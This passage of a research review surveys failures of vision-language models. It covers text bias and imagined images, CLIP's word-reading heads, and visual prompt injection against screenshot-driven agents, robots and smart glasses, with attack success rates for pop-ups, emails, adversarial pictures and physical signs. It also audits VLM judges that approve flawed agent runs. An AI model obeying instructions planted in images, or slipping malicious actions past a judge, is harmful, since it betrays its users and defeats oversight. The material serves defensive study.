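A model might also attend to the right line but misread it, for example by getting a digit wrong in the total on a receipt. Darkening the surrounding text might then help it read the line, so the gains could come partly from better perception, not only from better use of what the model had already perceived. All four tests ask models to find text, so they resemble document inspection more than cases where a false log contradicts a scene.

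### Text patterns and imagined pictures

The Mirage study showed that models describe images they never received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. They gave Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the model had declined to answer without the image.

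A probe could learn to tell these replies apart by topic or phrasing. To limit this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each question four times without changing its meaning, then paired versions of the same question that had received opposite labels. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, a linear probe identified the label in 75% of cases for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies was right in 62% and 59% of cases. On two other benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and the medical test MedXpertQA, the probes were less accurate and in some cases barely beat the word-based classifier.

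Another probe used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image and reached 96% to 97% accuracy on VQA-RAD. Part of that accuracy may come from the labeling method, because the researchers assigned the labels using the model's reply without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that the models have two ways of answering without using the image. With textual bias, the model infers the answer from the question's wording or from patterns in similar questions. With a "spurious image", it forms false visual content internally and answers as if it came from the image. They suggest that VQA-RAD mostly produces spurious images because its questions reveal little about the answer. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies as requiring the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

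They also measured how much the question alone helps the model:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer about a third less likely. But MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice tests, and the listed options may raise this score without any deeper pattern in the text.

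If the two mechanisms exist, removing questions whose wording gives away the answer would address only textual bias. "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" contains no such clue, yet it could still cause a model to form a spurious internal image of an X-ray with pneumonia. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore argue that addressing spurious images requires changing the model's internal representations.

The division is a hypothesis that no intervention has tested, and it may be less clear-cut than it sounds. If a model without an image falls back on an average of the usual images, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes, the training data determine that average, and changing the pairs of images and questions might help with both mechanisms. The experiment doesn't settle why GPT-5.1 did worse in the Mirage study when told to guess, because it did not compare a model that assumes an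 image is present with one told that the image is missing.

### The parts of CLIP that read words

Evidence from interventions is better for words inside the picture. *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reported that the model's processing of written words can be separated from its processing of visual content. The paper's defence against misleading words used a learned projection, a matrix that transforms CLIP's vectors, but the paper did not identify which parts of the model process the words.

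In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located those parts in five OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP. They pasted a wrong label onto each photograph and trained probes to read both the object and the word. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while the word became readable abruptly in the second half.

CLIP collects information about the whole picture in an extra "class token". For each attention head, the researchers measured

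text score = class token's attention to patches with words ÷ its attention to all patches,

added up over 10,000 images. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they stopped each one from writing to the class token and kept it disabled if this reduced the errors caused by words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point. This disabled only 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most 10.1% of heads in any model.

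On photographs with false labels, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 66.8% in the smallest model and from 61.9% to 78.6% in the largest. The five models regained about 60% to 73% of the accuracy they had lost when the labels were added. The heads therefore account for much of the misleading effect of words on CLIP, and the rest must come from other routes or from the labels covering part of the image.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found word-reading heads by breaking each head's output into simpler features and collecting the images that activated each feature. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, but those that activate a word-reading feature may share only similar writing. They chose the heads with many word-reading features for suppression.

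On Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 photographs with handwritten notes, this raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6% to 82.4%. The heads chosen by Hufe and colleagues' method gave 63.7%, or 70.7% when chosen with more data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point, or by 0.2 points when the software suppressed a head only if its output was unusually strong.

Disabling these heads also makes CLIP worse at reading. In a word-recognition test, the score of one of Hufe and colleagues' models fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, so such an encoder would be a poor choice for inspecting documents. It may also fail to protect a VLM, because LLaVA and similar models use the vectors of individual image patches, and the intervention only keeps words out of the class token. This could partly explain why a more robust encoder did not help LLaVA in the experiments with handwritten notes.

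### Training that rewards not watching

Deng and colleagues link text preference to an imbalance in training data, but later training can also make a model less sensitive to visual input. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Zekun Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning to answer questions about videos. At intervals during training, Xu tested the model on 640 other five-option questions about the order of events, first with the video frames in order and then with them shuffled. If the model relies on the order of the frames, shuffling them should often change its answers.

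For the first 16 training steps, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same after shuffling. Over roughly the next dozen steps this rose to 91%, and a second training run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve. Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

*r* = 0.9*a* + 0.1*f* − λ*h*.

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is correct, and *f* is 1 if the format is right. The penalty term *h* is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

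| Penalty strength λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy on the original videos |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

Xu suggests that the penalty removed accuracy that the model had gained through shortcuts. The reward formula also allows a less favourable explanation, because with λ = 1, a correct answer in the right format that stays correct when the frames are shuffled earns 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The penalty could therefore have trained the model to give some wrong answers or to change its answers whenever frames looked out of order.

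An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the video. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so the model could have answered from individual frames. The test measures how much the answer depends on the order of events. That order is important when a model judges robot attempts, but ignoring it isn't the same as relying on text.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Xu applied it for 50 steps before the sudden rise, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%, but the share stayed at about 78% to 88% when Xu applied it for 50 steps after the habit had formed. This result comes from one model and one form of penalty, but it gives developers a reason to test for visual sensitivity throughout training, since a high final accuracy score could hide the change.

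## Attacks on agents through instructions in images

The sticker in the simulated home misled the robot about what an object was, but the robot was still trying to fetch what its user wanted. An instruction in an image can replace the task. For example, an agent sorting its user's email may open a message containing an instruction to upload a private file, and then upload it. Such an instruction can lead the agent to do anything it has permission to do, whereas a false label usually causes an error about the thing it labels.

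Some signs both misdescribe a scene and influence what an agent does. A sign that falsely describes a roof as safe gives no order, but a drone looking for somewhere to land will act on it. Researchers often count both instructions and false descriptions as prompt injection, so readers need to check which kind an experiment used.

### How an agent works from screenshots

OpenAI trained Operator, an agent built on GPT-4o, to look at the screen and use a cursor and keyboard as a person would. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe each step of such an agent with three equations:

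*y*ₜ = *M*(*I*ₜ, *b*, *h*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = *P*(*y*ₜ)

*E*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*E*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

At step *t*, the model *M* receives the screenshot *I*ₜ, the user's task *b* and the history *h*ₜ of earlier steps, and writes a reply *y*ₜ. An ordinary program, the parser *P*, turns the reply into an action *a*ₜ, such as a click or a typed command. The action causes a transition *T* in the computer's state from *E*ₜ to *E*ₜ₊₁, and the software takes a new screenshot for the next step.

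The user wrote the task, but the content of the screenshot may come from many people. A single screen can show the browser's own buttons, a shop's checkout form, a stranger's product review and an advertisement. The page's code records that the advertisement came from another company, but the screenshot keeps only its pixels. The model has to infer from appearance alone which words come from someone it should obey.

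A VLM judge that later reviews the run receives the same screenshots, so an instruction aimed at the agent also reaches the judge. The experiments below test agents and camera-based assistants, but none tests a judge reviewing such screenshots.

### Pop-ups, emails and chat messages

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) reports an early experiment in which the attacker had almost every advantage. Agents using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks with pop-ups added to their screens. On average, they clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared.

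The attacker in this test knew what the user had asked for, which a real advertiser rarely would. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o on web tasks. The researchers also did not connect the pop-ups to anything, so the study shows that the agents of 2024 were easy to distract, but not how much damage a distraction would do.

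*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works, and who only supplies content that an outsider could place on a real platform, such as an advertisement, a chat message or an email. Its 306 test cases use working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user gives the agent a harmless task and leaves it unsupervised, and the injected text contains an instruction to do something else, such as delete a file or leak private data.

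The tests covered computer-use agents, which control a whole machine, including its files, and browser-use agents, which work only on web pages. Three language models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had tried the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Their votes matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the malicious task.

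| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
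| Browser use, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

In the browser-use tests, the injected text was also in the page's code, which the agents can read, so the results do not measure attacks through pixels alone. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, must have received the instructions through the code. Only the computer-use rows, for agents that work from screenshots, come close to testing instructions in images.

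Claude Sonnet 3.7 was tested in both kinds of agent, with very different results. Cao and colleagues credit the lower computer-use rates to Anthropic's training against injection and an extra layer of defence in its agent software. Those defences may explain the results on the shopping, travel and news sites, but on Messenger the model did worse as a computer-use agent. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defences.

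An instruction succeeded more often when it resembled the user's task. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user had asked for summaries. This could explain why the computer-use agents were more vulnerable on Messenger and email than on the news site, where a request involving the user's files looks out of place. An agent that only inspects and reports may be safer than one that normally sends messages, although Cao and colleagues compared only these two tasks for one model.

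### An advertiser with a copy of the model

A picture can also redirect a model without containing readable words. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on web agents. It is unrelated to the Stanford study of the same name, in which models described images they had not been given.

The attacker is a merchant or advertiser who controls one picture, about 300 by 300 pixels, on an otherwise trustworthy page. The attacker also has a full copy of the agent's model and can calculate how changes to the picture affect the model's reply. Dai and colleagues tested small open models in SeeAct, a framework for web agents, and in the agent software OpenClaw, using saved screenshots for 163 tasks on 137 websites. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's action as its next step. For comparison, they also put a plain written instruction in the same region.

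| Agent and model | Written instruction | Computed picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 6.0% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 11B | 8.6% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 3.7% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.0% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.7% | 98.5% |

The small models usually ignored the written instruction, but ignoring written instructions does not make a model secure against an attacker who can study its internals. Operators who run open models face this risk more than customers of closed ones, because anyone can download an open model's weights. Dai and colleagues did not test closed models, and their method needs access to a model's internals.

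They also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their picture and one with a rival attack, and asked which looked malicious. The participants picked the rival in 278 of 300 comparisons. Because participants had to choose one of the two, the result shows that the computed pictures look less suspicious than the rival attacks, but not how often a reviewer would notice one on an ordinary page.

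### Reading an instruction and acting on it

An attack can fail because the agent never reads the instruction, because it reads the instruction and declines, or because it tries to follow the instruction and fails. A single success rate does not distinguish these cases. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether the instruction was read and whether it was acted on.

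In one study, researchers exploited the fact that software often shrinks a picture before a model sees it. They generated 300 images of textured scenes, such as dense foliage, each containing a hidden instruction. They counted an image as a success if a model did not report the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. The success rate averaged 58.75% across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash.

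The effect depends on extreme shrinking. The average fell to 17.7% at 128 pixels, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. A system that sends screenshots at nearly full size is at little risk from these particular images, while one that makes thumbnails of a long recording is at more risk. In such a system, a person who checks the original picture may see something different from what the model received. However, the researchers defined success by what the models reported at full size and did not test whether people could see the text.

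They then placed the images on web pages and let two agents work there.

| Share of runs | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline images | Gemini 3 Flash, new images | GPT-4o, baseline images | GPT-4o, new images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent reports the instruction | 37.3% | 67.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Agent takes a related harmful action | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The new images made both agents much more likely to read the instruction, but the agents rarely acted on it. Gemini 3 Flash took a harmful action in about 6% of the runs in which it reported the instruction, and GPT-4o did so in about 12%. With 300 images, Gemini took five more harmful actions on the new images than on the baseline images, and GPT-4o took six more. These differences could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence of some influence on agents, not of reliable hijacking.

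AgentHijack traces the attack one stage further, to its effect on the computer. Like the web-agent study MIRAGE, it uses images computed separately for each model instead of readable text. Liu and colleagues tested five open models in isolated machines on all 120 combinations of 15 malicious goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks. They recorded whether the model wrote the attacker's command, whether the parser accepted it as an action, and whether the computer changed as the attacker intended.

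| Model | Writes the command | Parser accepts it | Computer changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 runs | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command every time but never did any damage, because it clicked in the wrong places and drifted off the task. A more competent model with the same weakness would be more dangerous, so a low rate of final harm is reassuring only if the agent also does well at ordinary tasks.

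In some successful attacks, the agent carried out the malicious command and then went back to the user's task. A judge that only checks whether the user's task was completed could approve such a run. The judge would need screenshots or the action history from the middle of the run to see what else the agent did.

The attack also depended on the picture's position. The picture worked in 11 of 12 tests at the position the researchers had computed it for, and in none of 96 tests at eight other positions. A change of page layout might therefore stop this attack, but it would not stop one that used a legible sentence.

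### Cameras in the world

A robot or a pair of smart glasses takes in whatever text is in front of its camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs on systems that use a VLM to choose an action. The attacker can't touch the machine or its software, but knows the machine's task and the developer's instructions to the model, and can test signs on the same model in advance.

The researchers used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B for three jobs: choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding what a car should do next, and finding a particular police car from the air. They also printed signs for a small robot car that faced an obstacle and should have stopped. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The results for the first three jobs come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

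| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving decisions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, two set-ups | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter because a weak model sometimes makes the attacker's preferred mistake by itself. InternVL made that mistake in 51.3% of driving decisions with the sign and 33.1% without it, so the sign added only about 18 points. For GPT-4o, almost all of the errors came from the sign.

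Burbano and colleagues describe all of these attacks as hijacked commands, but only some use instructions. The driving signs told the vehicle what to do, while the signs in two other tests made false claims about the scene. In the police-car test, the sign misidentified a civilian car, and in a simulated flight, it marked a debris-covered roof as safe. The drone in that simulation always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the roof with debris in 92% of runs when there was one.

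In its explanations for the robot car, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to continue. A monitor that checks only whether the model noticed the obstacle would have passed these responses. A written explanation may not reflect the cause of a decision, but here the decision did change with the sign.

In *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied attacks on wearable devices, whose users may be relying on a model's answer to cross a room. They printed malicious instructions, placed them in real indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses and gave the photographs to 12 models. The attacker knew the kind of place but not the question the wearer would ask.

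Three of the six attacks affected decisions, by making the model refuse to help, give the wrong direction to an exit or overlook a hazard such as stairs. The others produced abusive language, a biased description of a person or a slanted account of an event. Qwen3-VL-235B followed the instruction in every test of the three attacks on decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 88% of the hazard tests and GPT-4o failed 62%, while Gemini 3 Flash passed them all. But Gemini 3 Flash was no safer overall, failing 54% of the direction tests and 92% of the tests for biased descriptions of people.

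A wrong direction counted as a successful attack only if the model gave it as its own answer, without attributing it to the text in the scene. This excluded harmless replies in which the model reported a notice's claim without presenting it to the wearer as fact.

Distance weakened the attacks. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres, and GPT-4o's fell from 26% to zero. Dim light and an oblique view made less difference. The researchers also used Chinese and German instructions, which the models could read but some wearers would not be able to. As with the two-layer lettering in the earlier reading experiments, a person standing in the same place may not notice what the model is responding to.

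Text in a scene can also do harm without changing the model's answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for text that makes a model reason for much longer. On road scenes, decisions took up to 6.96 times as long, and up to 4.74 times as long with printed text. At the higher figure, a safety guard that normally takes two seconds would need about 14, so a correct alarm might come too late.

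### Whether better readers are easier to redirect

In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025), every model could read instructions written on a photograph of a tiger, but only the larger ones followed them. LLaVA models with 8 to 32 billion parameters still described the tiger, while the 72-billion-parameter version followed a simple instruction. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o also followed a harder instruction to pretend the photograph showed something else. Zhu attributes the difference to larger models being better at following instructions in general.

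That comparison used a single photograph, but the wearable-device study supports its result more broadly. The table shows results averaged across the six kinds of attack for pairs of models from the same developer.

| Smaller model | Success of attacks | Larger model | Success of attacks |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 35% | Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% |
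| GPT-4o mini | 11% | GPT-4o | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% |

The larger model was easier to redirect in all four pairs. In CHAI, GPT-4o also followed signs more often than the much smaller InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading ability. Size is not the only influence, since Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower rate than Qwen3-VL-30B. The small Claude model in the table is also newer than the large one, so later training may account for some of the gap between them.

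AgentHijack found the opposite for one pair of models, with attacks causing real damage four times as often on Qwen3.5-4B as on Qwen3.5-9B. But its images contain no readable instructions, so skill at reading and obeying text probably does not matter in the same way.

The pattern no longer holds among the leading closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. On a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. A model that reads images better can follow more of the instructions it finds in them, but developers can also train it to refuse them. The 2025 finding is therefore a reasonable guide to models without such training, but not to the newest closed models.

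### The rates that developers report

Developers now publish injection tests of their own products, and the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card that Anthropic released in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, with the model reasoning at length before it acted, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

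Five months later, Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's test of browser agents, the attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. The 2.0% on Gray Swan's test is the rate after 15 attempts. These tests cover prompt injection in general, including text hidden in a page's code, so they don't measure how well Opus 5 resists instructions in images. Even if the scenarios are typical of real attacks, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% bound.

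OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when an attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content, a category that includes instructions in screenshots.

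These numbers should not be used to rank products or be compared with the academic ones, because the tests differ. Zhang and colleagues counted clicks per step, Cao and colleagues counted completed malicious tasks, and Dai and colleagues measured the next action on a saved page. The attacker's access ranged from emailing the target as a stranger to having a full copy of the model. Some tests included the finished product's safeguards, while others tested the model alone.

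The number of attempts makes an especially large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 10%, this gives 79% after 15 attempts. But attempts in the same scenario are rarely independent. If a model always fails in one tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, its rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 15.

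The Opus 4.6 figures lie between these extremes. If attempts were independent, a rate of 17.8% after one attempt would have grown to 78.6% after about eight, but the test took up to 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, so nobody can calculate the rate after 15 or 200 attempts from the rate after one without the results for each scenario.

The relevant figure depends on how often an attacker can try. An attacker who tapes a sign to a wall may get one chance as a robot drives past, but one who can email an agent every day can keep trying until a message works.

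## Audits of models that judge work from screenshots

Developers often use a VLM judge to decide whether an agent did what its user asked. The judge works from screenshots and often from the agent's own account of its work. Such judges score benchmarks, supply training rewards, and can review deployed agents.

A more direct method is to have a program check the result, for example by looking for the new appointment in the calendar. But each task needs its own separately engineered check (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*). Such checks also work poorly in everyday commercial apps, because outside software can't easily read data such as balances and orders (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *MobileGym*). Screenshots are much easier to get, so many benchmark designers use judges instead.

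### Choosing the better of two answers

The clearest measurements of how much a judge uses the image come from a simpler job than reviewing an agent. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave judges a question about an image and two proposed answers, and asked which answer was better. They compared the choices with human preferences on two benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and the more difficult VL-RewardBench, after correcting mistakes in the human labels. They then repeated the test without the images and calculated

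image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it. The difference, 0.99 points, is its image reliance score. Random guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o kept 94% of its above-chance accuracy without the image. The highest image reliance score among six models on the two benchmarks was 4.02 points. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored one point lower with the image than without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

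As with other blind tests, a small gain in accuracy from adding the image doesn't prove that a judge ignores it, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. If the image corrected 100 of 1,000 verdicts and made 90 others wrong, it would have changed 190 verdicts but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

### A preference for the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues trace the low scores to informativeness bias, a tendency to choose the more detailed answer even when the image contradicts it. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, which the photograph doesn't show. It chose the answer with an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench, over the one that correctly said the name wasn't visible.

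To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Its choices matched those of human annotators in 91% and 94% of samples from the two benchmarks. The researchers then split the pairs according to whether people preferred the fuller answer, and defined

informativeness bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is better − accuracy when the fuller answer is worse.

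An unbiased judge would score close to zero. The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and its last column is for BIRCH, the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Judge | Fuller answer better | Fuller answer worse | Bias in points | Fuller answer worse, with BIRCH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 46.2% |
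| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 52.0% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 44.4% |

When the fuller answer was the worse one, accuracy fell by 40.6 to 59.0 percentage points for the first four judges, and all five did worse than chance. This doesn't show in GPT-4o's overall accuracy because people preferred the fuller answer in 68% of the pairs. A rule that always picked the fuller answer, without any image, would score about 68%, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the image. When the researchers balanced the pairs where the fuller answer was better with those where it was worse, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

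Judging instructions often ask for depth and detail as well as accuracy, which may encourage the bias, although the human annotators used the same criteria. Length explains part of the bias, since fuller answers tend to be longer. When the researchers padded the shorter answers to equal length without adding information, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

The same models often answered correctly when the researchers asked them the question directly. For example, the judge that had accepted the invented park name replied that the picture gave no name. This suggests that the judge could get the information it needed from the picture, but Zou and colleagues give only examples and do not report how often this holds.

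In a related experiment, GPT-4o first answered the question itself and then used its answer as a reference for comparing the two candidates. Its accuracy on pairs where the fuller answer was worse rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points because it also rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

BIRCH builds the reference from the candidate answers instead. The judge checks both answers against the image, corrects or removes claims the image doesn't support, and merges the rest into one text. It then compares each original answer with that text. This takes one extra model call. It raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, and all eight judges in the study improved on both benchmarks.

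GPT-4o still chose the worse answer in more than half of the misleading pairs. One cause is that the judge can copy a candidate's mistake into the reference. In one case, the reference repeated a candidate's figure of 5.2 million when the correct figure was 5,200 million.

### Going along with the agent

A judge of an agent's work usually has to accept or reject a single run, without another to compare it with. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade et al., 2025) describes a related fault in this setting, called agreement bias. Multimodal judges tend to favour whatever is in their context, and often write reasoning that justifies an agent's flawed behaviour. Andrade and colleagues found this bias in judges of web navigation, computer use and robotic manipulation.

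They propose having the judge describe what completing the task should involve before it receives the run, then assess the run against that description. Unlike BIRCH's reference, a description written in advance can't include a false claim taken from the work under review.

Khalifa and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an agent's written reasoning can change a judge's verdict even when the screenshots stay the same. Execution logs can have a similar effect when shown alongside video. In ordinary runs, the average effect of the reasoning is small. Wang and colleagues gave judges three screenshots from each run, with and without the agent's reasoning. Adding the reasoning left accuracy at 84.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and raised it from 87.3% to 88.9% for GPT-5-mini.

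An average like this could hide two opposite effects if the reasoning helps judges recognise real successes but also persuades them to accept failures. Cai and colleagues found this pattern when they added explanations to proposed answers.

### How far verdicts match careful labels

Several audits have found screenshot judges fairly reliable. For *WindowsWorld*, two people graded 100 agent runs that included 518 intermediate checkpoints, such as whether the right file was open. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, agreed with their consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 on the checkpoints and 0.83 on the final verdicts. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

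κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even when kappa is high, a sizable share of a judge's approvals can be wrong if few runs succeed, and the best agent in *WindowsWorld* completed about 20% of its tasks. Suppose that people count 20 of 100 runs as successes, and the judge approves those 20 plus six failures. Observed agreement is 94%, chance agreement is 64.4%, and kappa is 0.83, but six of the judge's 26 approvals (23%) are wrong.

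MobileGym is a simulated phone that stores the state of its apps as structured data. A program can compare the data before and after a run to check a judge, without relying on people to interpret screenshots. Wu and colleagues report a misjudgment rate of 10.2% in their audit of VLM judging.

The stored data also reveal changes the user never asked for, such as an unintended message. Between 4.7% and 14.5% of runs had such side effects, depending on the agent. Screenshots may not show them, so a judge and a human labeller who both work from screenshots can agree on a wrong verdict.

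The mobile-judge benchmark by Wang and colleagues, from August 2026, covers 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run. Pairs of labellers initially agreed 88.4% of the time, so some runs were hard for people to judge too, and the labellers settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers combined six methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

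The most accurate judge received the task, the list of actions and up to 48 reduced-size screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning. The table compares it with judges that use methods from two existing benchmarks, SPA-Bench and A3. The last two columns are calculated from each judge's published precision and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
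| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
| Simple method, GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 14% | 5% |
| SPA-Bench method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 8% | 22% |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| A3 method with sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 6% | 36% |

The last two judges differ by only two points in accuracy but make opposite errors. The Qwen judge would let many failures into a training set, while the GPT-5-mini judge would discard more than a third of the successes. The model matters as well as the method, since the SPA-Bench method accepted 40% of failures with Qwen and 8% with Claude.

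A judge can also do well when it relies mainly on text. The method from another benchmark, AndroidArena, primarily uses text that lists the agent's actions and the elements on each screen, and it reached 88.2% with GPT-5-mini. The element lists come from the phone's software, so they are better evidence of what was on the screen than the agent's own account would be.

### What judges wrongly approve

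Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five methods taken from existing benchmarks had judged wrongly. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them false rejects, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of them false accepts. The researchers sorted the false accepts into three categories.

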